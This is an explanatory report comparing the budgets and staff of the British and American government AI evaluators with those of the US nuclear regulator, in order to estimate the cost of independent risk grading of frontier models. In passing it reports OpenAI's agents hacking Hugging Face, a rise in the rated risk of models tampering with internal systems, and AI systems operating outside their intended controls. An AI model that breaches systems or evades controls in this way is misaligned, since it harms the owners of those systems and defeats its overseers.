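# Budgets and technical staffing of government AI evaluators compared with nuclear and drug regulators

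## What an evaluator does, what a regulator does, and how their size is counted

Frontier models are AI models that are among the most capable at the time they are made. Since 2023, governments have set up expert bodies to find out whether these models could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a protected network, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. Two of these bodies are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally named the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until autumn 2026. Both are small compared with the agencies that oversee older hazardous technologies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, each have thousands of staff and decades-old funding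 arrangements.

People who set or defend AI budgets may want to compare government AI evaluators with nuclear and drug regulators to estimate the cost of external classification, in which a body independent of the developer assigns a model's risk level. The comparison can mislead because the bodies do different jobs and their published figures count different things.

### Who grades a model today

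For now the developer does the grading. It writes its own framework, tests its own model and decides which level the model has reached.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tracks three areas of dangerous capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), including cybersecurity and a combined area for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them while it is still in development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's management decides.

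On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting the framework that defines these capability levels. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Within 25 days, one company had tested the model, graded it and begun to rewrite the framework used to grade it. The latest published version of that framework still appears to be version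 2, from April 2025.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still uses numbered safety levels for existing models but has dropped them for future ones. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to pause development if the next set was not ready in time. The label at first covered models too, but since October 2024 it has covered only the safeguards. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "ASL-3" still describes protections around existing models, such as classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. For more capable future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify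 what sort of argument a developer should make about the risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page last updated on 2 December.

Anthropic now answers the question "what level is this model?" with a long document. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it contains Claude's own review of the assessment. Anthropic now grades risks in words. It raised the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge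 of the policy, make the final decision on whether such an assessment is adequate.

Outsiders have a limited role in this. The policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that a public reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board, can request a review in other cases. The reviewers publish comments but do not set the grade. Anthropic calls the whole practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it, which matters to anyone hoping to contract out the work. In the same document, the company argues that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best with what amounts to external classification, in which third parties would determine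 which developers owe a risk analysis and whether the analysis is good enough.

Governments see some models before release because developers agree to show them. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets early access by working closely with the companies, and it aims to "support their safety-related decisions", which the companies still make themselves. CAISI also tests models by voluntary agreement.

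American policy in 2026 has so far followed this pattern. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that includes internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that Washington was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote more bluntly that the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Legislators elsewhere have gone further, though GovAI points out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all drew on the developers' own frameworks. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November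 without an order from any regulator. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Research, testing, classification, licensing

A public body can do four different jobs with frontier models. They rise in cost, in the sense that the least a body can spend and still do the job properly goes up from research to testing, from testing to classification, and from classification to licensing with inspection. (Actual spending need not follow that order. A rich research institute can easily outspend a poor licensing office.)

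A staff of any size can do research. They choose their own questions, such as how to measure whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and publish methods that others can use. The AI Security Institute gives away much of its testing software and funds outside research through grants. A late or inconclusive project doesn't delay any company's permission to sell a product.

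Testing commits the same people to a particular model and a release date. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and repeated attempts so that a test does not understate it. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A government tester faces the same difficulty and knows less about the model than its developer does. But it can limit its work by skipping a model, testing for hacking but not biology, or reporting its findings without a verdict.

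A body that classifies models does not have that choice. It must grade every model in its remit, on time, and give reasons that hold up when a developer with a great deal of money at stake disputes them. It must also judge the safeguards, because an AI safety level combines a grade of risk with the protections required at that grade. Much of the evidence calls for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

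A model crosses the current version of that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Dramatic acceleration means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in an ordinary year, and at double the pace it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. To apply this test, an outside classifier would need to establish the ordinary rate, measure the present one and decide how much of the difference automation explains, largely from records that the developer holds. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult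 to operationalize".

Other industries handle such questions through a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as a goal, and the company doubts that it can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A classifier would therefore have to do research as well as casework, developing part of its standard of proof while applying it.

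Licensing with inspection adds the power to refuse permission and the duty to keep monitoring the firm. A licensing body sets conditions, checks on site that the firm meets them, investigates accidents and can withdraw its permission. The NRC permanently stations resident inspectors at the sites they oversee. An AI equivalent would have to start well before a product reaches the market. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers containment of models during research, then monitoring while the company's own staff use them, and finally protection against misuse by the public.

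The AI industry's closest equivalent to a resident inspector is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes legislation that would cover them along with risk assessment, testing and auditing. Anthropic's current arrangement is voluntary, so there is no licence that its evaluators could suspend.

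UK AISI and CAISI do research and testing, while the NRC and the FDA license and inspect. External classification falls between these two kinds of work, so a budget copied from an evaluator or a regulator would not fit it.

The NRC and the FDA are nonetheless the usual comparisons, because both judge technical evidence from firms that know more about their products than the government does. Both can also refuse permission, which gives those firms a strong reason to produce the evidence.

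### Counting people and money

Agencies count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people working half time count as one FTE, and an engineer who joins halfway through the year adds half an FTE. An agency's FTE figure can therefore differ from the number of people on its payroll on a given day, and from the number of posts it has permission to fill. Contractors are usually not counted, so the figure understates how much labor an agency uses if it relies on them.

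Which staff are counted matters as much as the unit they are counted in. The AI Security Institute advertises more than 100 technical staff but gives no number for its policy, operations and strategy teams. A regulator's published total normally includes all staff, such as lawyers and payroll clerks. Dividing a regulator's total by an evaluator's technical headcount will therefore exaggerate the gap, perhaps badly.

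An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency from general taxation. An authorisation permits such a grant but gives the agency no money to spend. Press reports often confuse the two. A user fee is a charge that a regulated company pays towards the cost of its regulator. The NRC and the FDA both collect user fees, so their total budgets are larger than what they take from taxpayers, and anyone comparing budgets fairly has to state which amount they are using.

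Loaded cost is what an agency spends on one employee in a year, including salary, benefits, space, equipment and administration. Multiplying it by FTE gives the staff part of a budget. Dividing a budget by the number of staff does not give loaded cost, because budgets also cover other spending and sometimes omit large resources. For example, UK AISI puts more than £15 million into grants, and it has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its yearly funding. A body without that access would have to pay for computing from its own budget.

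The most common mistake is to read a multi-year total as a yearly budget. British governments often set funding for several years at once, while the US Congress normally appropriates it year by year, so figures from the two countries can cover different lengths of time. For example, if a government promises a hypothetical institute with 250 staff £200 million over four years, the institute's yearly budget is £50 million. Treating the £200 million as a yearly budget overstates it fourfold and distorts every figure calculated from it, such as the budget per employee.

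| | £200 million over four years (correct) | £200 million a year (misread) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £50 million | £200 million |
| Spending per employee | £200,000 | £800,000 |
| A regulator with £1 billion a year is larger by | 20 times | 5 times |

Misreading a multi-year sum as an annual budget makes the institute look both lavishly funded, at £800,000 per employee, and nearly adequate, at a fifth of the regulator's size. Dividing the sum by the number of financial years it covers gives the annual figure. UK AISI's £66 million needs no such adjustment because it is quoted "per financial year".

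## What the British and American AI evaluators have

UK AISI has a planned budget of £60 million for the current financial year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has about $10 million a year. At October's exchange rate of roughly $1.34 to the pound, the British budget is about $80 million, eight times the American one. That figure excludes an extra £120 million that the British government announced in October 2026.

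Some sums in the table are firmer than others. A planned sum is what a department intends to spend, a requested sum is what the US administration has asked Congress for, and an enacted sum is what Congress has granted. The British financial year runs from April to March and the American one from October to September, so US fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

| Body and period | Money | Status | Staff |
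|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, 2023 | £100 million | Announced as start-up money | – |
| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned | More than 100 technical |
| UK AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year (£240 million in all) | Planned | – |
| UK AISI, new money | £120 million | Announced October 2026, no period given | – |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted | Perhaps 40 at most (estimate) |
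| CAISSI, technology loan | $10 million over two years | Loan | – |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested | – |
| CAISSI, bills in Congress | About $100 million a year | Authorisation, proposed | – |

### Britain's £60 million a year

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* traces the idea to a meeting earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The institute took its present name in February 2025. In the accompanying statement, included in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then science secretary, linked managing AI's risks to national security.

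On 30 October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent until July 2026, published research budgets up to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations". The plan therefore has no visible provision for a new duty such as classifying every frontier model, and anyone proposing that duty should treat its cost as additional.

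Going from £66 million to £60 million is a 9% cut before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than the institute had in 2025/26. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow in real terms over the same period. The institute's budget is the smallest of the nine lines in the plan. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets £558 million over the four years, more than twice the institute's £240 million.

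These are plans, and the department warned that actual spending might differ. It had given itself more freedom to move money between years, and to take money from programmes that underspend and give more to those that do well. The institute's actual cost would appear as its "outturn", the term British accounts use for money spent.

Out-Law News reported that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million to the institute in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead. This is the same money as the four years at £60 million, so adding the two would count it twice.

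The £360 million that The New York Times quoted in May 2026 is harder to explain, because the newspaper gave no breakdown. The budgets for 2025/26 (£66 million) and the four later years (£240 million) add up to £306 million, which is £54 million less. The gap is close to one more year's budget, so the most likely explanation is that the total also covers 2024/25. It may instead include money from outside the research budget, since DSIT's plan lists only research spending. The £240 million and the £120 million announced in October also add up to £360 million, but this is a coincidence, because the newspaper printed its figure five months before that announcement.

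### The extra £120 million

The government announced the new money on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as "an additional £120 million investment" for testing AI systems, research and the development of technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. It is probably a total for several years, because the same announcement promised another sum, £10 million for work on how AI will reshape jobs, "per year".

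The comparison depends heavily on how many years the new money covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the sum to $161 million, which a reader could easily mistake for an annual sum and compare with CAISI's $10 million a year. The next table adds the new money to the planned £60 million under four assumptions.

| If the £120 million covers | Added per year | UK AISI's yearly budget | In dollars | Multiple of CAISSI's $10 million |
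|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million | $241 million | 24 |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | $161 million | 16 |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | $134 million | 13 |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | $121 million | 12 |

The existing plan runs to March 2030. If the new money also runs until then, it covers either all four years of the plan or the three that have not yet begun, and the institute will have £90 million to £100 million a year. That is a reasonable working estimate until the government publishes a yearly breakdown. Even £90 million a year would be 50% more than in the October 2025 plan.

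Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, about a sixth of which goes to the institute. Of the rest, £40 million goes to a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, £70 million to a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million to using AI in cyber defence. Some of this work is close to the institute's own, and the new bodies will probably want to hire some of the same people. But none of this money is part of the institute's budget, and counting the whole package as spending on AI evaluation would greatly overstate that spending.

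### How many people work at UK AISI

The best official figure for the institute's technical staff is in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), where Emran Mian, the department's most senior civil servant, wrote that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff". The New York Times reported that it had "roughly 100 employees" in total. These figures are hard to reconcile because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper's number is most likely the technical headcount.

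The total headcount must then be higher, perhaps by a lot. If we assume that non-technical staff make up between a quarter and a half of the institute, 100 technical staff would mean a total of 133 to 200 people. The 2025/26 budget is £660,000 per technical employee, but only £330,000 per person if the total is 200.

Neither figure is close to what the staff earn. According to The New York Times, nobody below the senior leadership can earn more than £145,000 a year. If all 100 technical staff earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the 2025/26 budget. Pensions, payroll taxes and other employees would raise the share, but a large part of the money must go on other things, such as grants, contracts and computing. The number of technical staff could therefore double without doubling the budget, unless computing and contracts had to grow at the same rate.

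Payroll figures also leave out some of the people who do the work. At the end of March 2026, DSIT had 186 staff on loan from other organisations, 127 of them on longer-term loans. The core department also had 253 contractors earning at least £245 a day. The department and its agencies spent £104 million on consultants during the year, twice as much as the year before, and £92 million on temporary staff, up from £36 million. The institute's parent department thus relied heavily on people outside its permanent workforce, but these figures cover far more than AI and don't show how many of those people worked at the institute. The New York Times found that the institute draws staff from the intelligence agencies as well as from universities and technology companies. Its interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

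By the time of the annual report the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, or about one a month since its creation, and had signed access agreements with the main developers. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. But the New York Times reported that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers get no information about how developers train their leading models. A classifier would need much of that information to judge a developer's argument, and would need legal powers or the developer's goodwill, not just money, to get it.

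### The move to the Prime Minister's office

Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT, the science department, in July 2026, the same month the department published its annual report. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, government minister Ruth Anderson told the Lords that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so the institute's description of itself as a research organisation inside DSIT is out of date.

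Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes about 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, and wanted an assurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. Anderson replied that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends cabinet. She also confirmed that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, would keep its £9.22 billion, the same figure DSIT's plan of the previous October gave for 2026/27. Computer Weekly reported no equivalent promise about the institute's £60 million, but the matching £9.22 billion figure and the Treasury's description of the £120 million as "additional" both suggest that the new government kept the old plan.

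It is now harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for the institute, because Narayan's post spans the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to him at both. In it, MPs raised the hacking of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Parliament has also had trouble reaching the institute directly. The Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request, and that the date offered fell in a recess, when its members would be away. This is a discourtesy from a research body, but legislators would demand much more of a body that graded companies' products, and it would need staff to meet those demands.

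### CAISSI's $10 million

The American centre sits in the Commerce Department, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, so it may have received less. It also has a $10 million technology loan, which adds $5 million a year for two years. With the full $10 million from Congress and one year of loan money, the centre would have had $15 million, less than a fifth of UK AISI's planned £60 million. A loan is a weaker basis for hiring than a grant, because it runs out and any repayment comes from later budgets.

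For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked Congress for $27 million. The increase had apparently not arrived by 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That ratio fits the planned £60 million, so it leaves out the extra money from October. Britain will now spend £10 million a year (about $13 million) on studying AI and jobs, more than the American centre's whole allocation.

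Bills in Congress would authorise about $100 million (roughly £75 million) a year for the centre. That would give CAISI more than UK AISI's original plan, but less than the £90 million or more that Britain now seems likely to spend. The bills would only authorise the money, so the $100 million is neither the centre's current budget nor the administration's request.

CAISI's budget puts a rough limit on its staff. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, contracts or travel. If a quarter of the budget goes to those, the rest pays for 30 people. These estimates exclude anyone whose salary comes from the loan or from another agency.

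Help from other agencies could make the centre's real capacity larger than its budget suggests. In November 2024, under its earlier name, it set up a taskforce on testing the national security risks of AI, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. These partners have expertise and facilities that a small office could not afford on $10 million, including weapons scientists with security clearances and laboratories equipped to check whether a model's advice would work. The partners pay their own staff, so the cost appears in their budgets. This arrangement suits occasional tests, but a classifier with deadlines would be taking a risk if it depended on people whom another department could recall. Its budget should either include their salaries or rest on a firm agreement to lend them.

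### Directors, publications and the White House

CAISI has had trouble keeping staff as well as paying them. ABC News reported that staff had left the centre, and that in April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since doubled as acting director. In an office of a few dozen people, losing a director and a handful of staff can remove a whole area of expertise. Even with an increase to $27 million, the centre would need time to build working teams.

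The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. ABC News contrasted the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. UK AISI published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* during 2025/26, although The New York Times noted that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Halting publication makes a budget harder to defend, because legislators and the public can't see what they are paying for.

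More recently, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter the centre's findings or tone them down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others said that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI's risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

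British experience gives the second argument some support. UK AISI moved to the centre of government in July and was promised £120 million in October. But several AI security incidents came to light between those dates and put pressure on ministers, so the move may have had little to do with the funding. The two arrangements also differ, since a British minister announced the move in Parliament and MPs at least know whom to question. The American reporting line is informal, and the public knows of it only through unnamed former officials.

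Political closeness may do a research body more good than harm. It is riskier for a body that assigns risk levels, because a developer rated high-risk, or a rival of one rated low-risk, could reasonably suspect political interference. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would reduce that suspicion, and both cost little compared with testing. CAISSI currently has no permanent director and does not publish reports regularly.

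### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also contains a simple form of external classification, with one "systemic risk" category that carries extra duties rather than a scale of levels. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, so officials can classify many models without testing them. The Commission can also designate other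 models itself. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that total is not comparable with UK AISI's 100 technical staff because it includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has other work under the Act.

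## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is staffed and paid for

The NRC had a budget of $971.5 million and 2,802 full-time equivalent staff (FTE) for fiscal 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. That budget is about 97 times CAISSI's $10 million, but only half of the NRC's staff work on reactors that are already running. The agency requested less for fiscal 2027, $892.3 million and 2,606 FTE. A House committee approved the $892.3 million in May (Rorie, *House Appropriations Committee passes energy and water bill*, 2026). The fiscal 2026 figures are still the latest enacted ones because Congress has not yet passed a full-year budget, and the current stopgap law expires on 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

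The real workforce is smaller than the budgeted one. In the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), which runs to the end of June, the agency expected to use only 2,453 FTE over the fiscal year, 349 fewer than its budget allowed. The request for 2,606 would cut 196 posts on paper and still leave room for about 150 more people than the NRC expected to have. (The status report also puts the fiscal 2026 budget at just over $1 billion, because it includes money left from earlier years.)

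### Where the staff work

| Part of the agency | FTE, fiscal 2026 (enacted) | Money, fiscal 2026 (enacted) | FTE, fiscal 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | 1,380 | $411.6 million | 1,276 |
| New reactors | 317 | $90.7 million | 306 |
| Materials and waste | 463 | $141.4 million | 419 |
| Corporate support | 574 | $309.0 million | 542 |
| Inspector General | 68 | $18.8 million | 63 |
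| Total | 2,802 | $971.5 million | 2,606 |

The operating reactors staff cover 95 power reactors and 29 smaller facilities, such as research reactors. The power reactors are at about 55 sites, judging by the agency's inspection totals. The materials and waste staff regulate fuel factories, closed reactors and users of radioactive material such as hospitals, so dividing all 2,802 staff by 95 reactors would count many people who never deal with a working reactor. Corporate support has a fifth of the staff but almost a third of the money, because it also pays for rent and most of the computer systems.

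Of the 1,380 FTE in the operating reactors line, 485 do oversight and 325 handle licensing requests from existing plants. Another 314 are supervisors and support staff, and 99 do research. The rest work mainly on emergency response, training, new rules and international matters. Adding the line's share of corporate support would bring the total to 1,747. A ratio of staff to reactors could sensibly use a count as narrow as 485 or as broad as 1,747.

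### Overseeing one plant

The NRC monitors operating plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000. Every plant gets the same basic oversight, and plants that perform badly get more.

A nuclear plant normally has a senior resident inspector and at least one other resident inspector, who watch tests and maintenance and follow up faults. The NRC has trouble keeping these posts filled. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although the NRC noted that this was better than in previous years.

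The residents do much of the baseline inspection, the set of checks that every plant receives. In 2000 this took about 2,165 hours per site a year, a figure that an NRC commissioner repeated when voting on changes to the programme in 2026. The hours for 2025 look much higher:

| Inspection-related work, 2025 | Hours | Hours per site |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspection | 184,433 | 3,353 |
| Inspections specific to one plant | 8,416 | 153 |
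| Performance assessment | 2,461 | 45 |
| Other activities | 84,145 | 1,530 |
| Total | 279,469 | 5,081 |

The 2025 baseline figure probably includes preparation and report-writing, which the older figure may leave out. Data from the first half of 2026 support this. Direct inspection averaged 640 hours per reactor, or about 61,000 hours for all 95, but staff recorded 84,457 hours of baseline inspection and 138,895 hours of inspection-related work in total. Each hour of direct inspection came with about 1.3 hours of other inspection-related work. If inspecting AI developers followed the same pattern, a budget that counted only the time spent with the developer would cover less than half of the work.

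Even the larger total accounts for only part of the oversight staff. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) assumes that one employee has 1,481 productive hours a year after leave, training and general administration. At that rate, the 2025 total equals about 189 people, or 3.4 per site. The oversight line used 489 FTE in fiscal 2025. The two periods differ by three months, but that can't explain a gap of 300 people. Many of those 300 probably run the programme from headquarters or work on security and emergency planning.

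Visiting specialists inspect what the resident inspectors aren't trained to judge. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a team spends 175 hours inspecting a plant's engineering every three years. Another team, now two people instead of four, also visits every three years to check whether the operator finds and fixes its own problems. This inspection averages 35 hours a year, according to NRC slides. Security specialists run drills in which mock attackers test the plant's guards.

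Reactor operators report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC combines these with its inspection findings, which it grades by colour from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. In 2025 it issued 299 findings, 293 green and six white. The NRC uses the combined results to place each reactor in a column of a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how much extra inspection the reactor gets. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best column and five in the next one, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

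Extra inspection takes little time at present. In the first half of 2026, reactors in the second column received an average of 676 hours of direct inspection, compared with 637 in the first column. No reactor was in the third or fourth. In 2025, inspections specific to one plant made up 3% of all inspection effort. Almost all oversight effort goes to checking plants with no known serious problem.

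### Reviewing a new reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor usually talks to the NRC long before it applies. It can submit parts of its technical case early in topical reports, each covering one subject, such as how the designer models the reactor core. The NRC estimates that reviewing each of its current topical reports will cost about $50,000 to $440,000, or roughly 150 to 1,400 staff hours. When the full application arrives, staff first check that it is complete. They then review the reactor's safety and environmental effects, sending the company questions as they work. A hearing follows, and then the commissioners make a decision.

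The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, is going through this process with a small reactor at Clinch River. The NRC projected that the safety and environmental reviews would cost $9.35 million. It calculates such projections by multiplying the expected hours by its hourly rate, which was $318 until this summer and is now $337. The projection therefore implies 28,000 to 29,000 hours, or a year's work for 19 or 20 people. The completeness check fell in fiscal 2025 and the main review in fiscal 2026, and the agency scheduled the permit for fiscal 2027, so the whole review takes at least a year and perhaps two. The review covers only construction, and the company will need another review and a separate licence before it can run the reactor.

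The NRC projected similar costs for reviewing other projects. It projected $10.4 million for a construction permit at Long Mott in Texas, and $21.0 million, or 62,000 to 66,000 hours, for Fermi America's application to build and operate four reactors.

The NRC can also certify a reactor design without approving a site for it. Its fiscal 2027 budget request set aside 15 full-time-equivalent staff and $3.7 million for one such review, of a small reactor. That sum leaves out most overheads; at $337 an hour, 15 people cost about $7.5 million a year. At the end of June the agency had no design certification application under review, so the company may well apply later than the budget assumed. An agency that must hire reviewers before the work arrives will sometimes have too many, and a body that classifies AI models would have the same problem whenever a developer delayed a model.

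### Who pays

Congress requires the NRC to recover roughly its whole budget, except for certain excluded activities, through fees on the companies it regulates.

| Fiscal 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total budget | $971.5 million |
| Excluded activities, paid for by taxpayers | $152.6 million |
| Fees to recover, after small billing adjustments | $818.8 million |
| – from hourly charges | $188.2 million |
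| – from annual charges | $630.6 million |

Half of the excluded money, $76.4 million, is fee relief, which includes discounts for small firms and exemptions for non-profit colleges. Another $20.6 million pays for international work, $19.2 million for preparing advanced reactor rules, and $14.4 million for homeland security. A further $19.4 million covers overheads that the NRC may no longer charge to developers of advanced reactors.

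Applicants and plant operators pay by the hour for work on their own case, such as a licence review or an inspection. To set the rate, the NRC adds up the pay and benefits of the staff who do such work ($361.3 million), the support for their programmes ($115.3 million) and the agency's general overheads ($312.3 million). It then divides the total by the hours those staff can work:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 FTE × 1,481 hours) = $337 an hour

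The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate of $337 comes to about $499,000 a year for each employee doing the work. About $154 of the hourly rate covers that employee's pay and benefits. Developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up the licensing of nuclear technology.

The NRC's hourly rate rose by 5.9% in fiscal 2026, mainly because staff left. The number of employees doing chargeable work fell by 121, or 7%, but the costs in the calculation fell by only 3%, so each remaining hour had to cover more of the overheads. Cutting a regulator's staff can therefore raise the hourly cost of its work.

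Each power reactor also pays an annual charge. The NRC takes the cost of regulating operating reactors, subtracts what it expects from hourly charges and makes a few small adjustments. That leaves $527.6 million, which it divides equally among the 95 reactors. Each pays $5.554 million, plus $325,000 towards the regulation of spent fuel and closed plants, for a total of $5.879 million. Congress caps the main charge at its 2015 level plus inflation, which is now $6.537 million.

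The annual charges bring in 77% of the fee income and don't depend on how many applications the NRC receives. Income from hourly fees is less steady. The NRC expected it to fall in fiscal 2026, partly because staff had finished reviewing a small reactor design by NuScale the year before. A classifier that charged developers only for each model it graded would also earn less in a year with few releases.

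Since 1 October 2026, there has also been a cap on what applicants pay for a review. In an announcement, the NRC said the caps would give applicants financial certainty and encourage efficiency. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant stops paying, and the NRC has to fund any remaining work from other sources.

Congress must approve the NRC's full budget each year, even though industry fees cover 84% of it. The NRC therefore had to cut back like other agencies when the federal government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025. It sent out fewer bills and did not complete some of that year's reactor inspections. Fees from developers would not protect an agency that classifies AI systems from this unless the law let it spend them without yearly approval from Congress.

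### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

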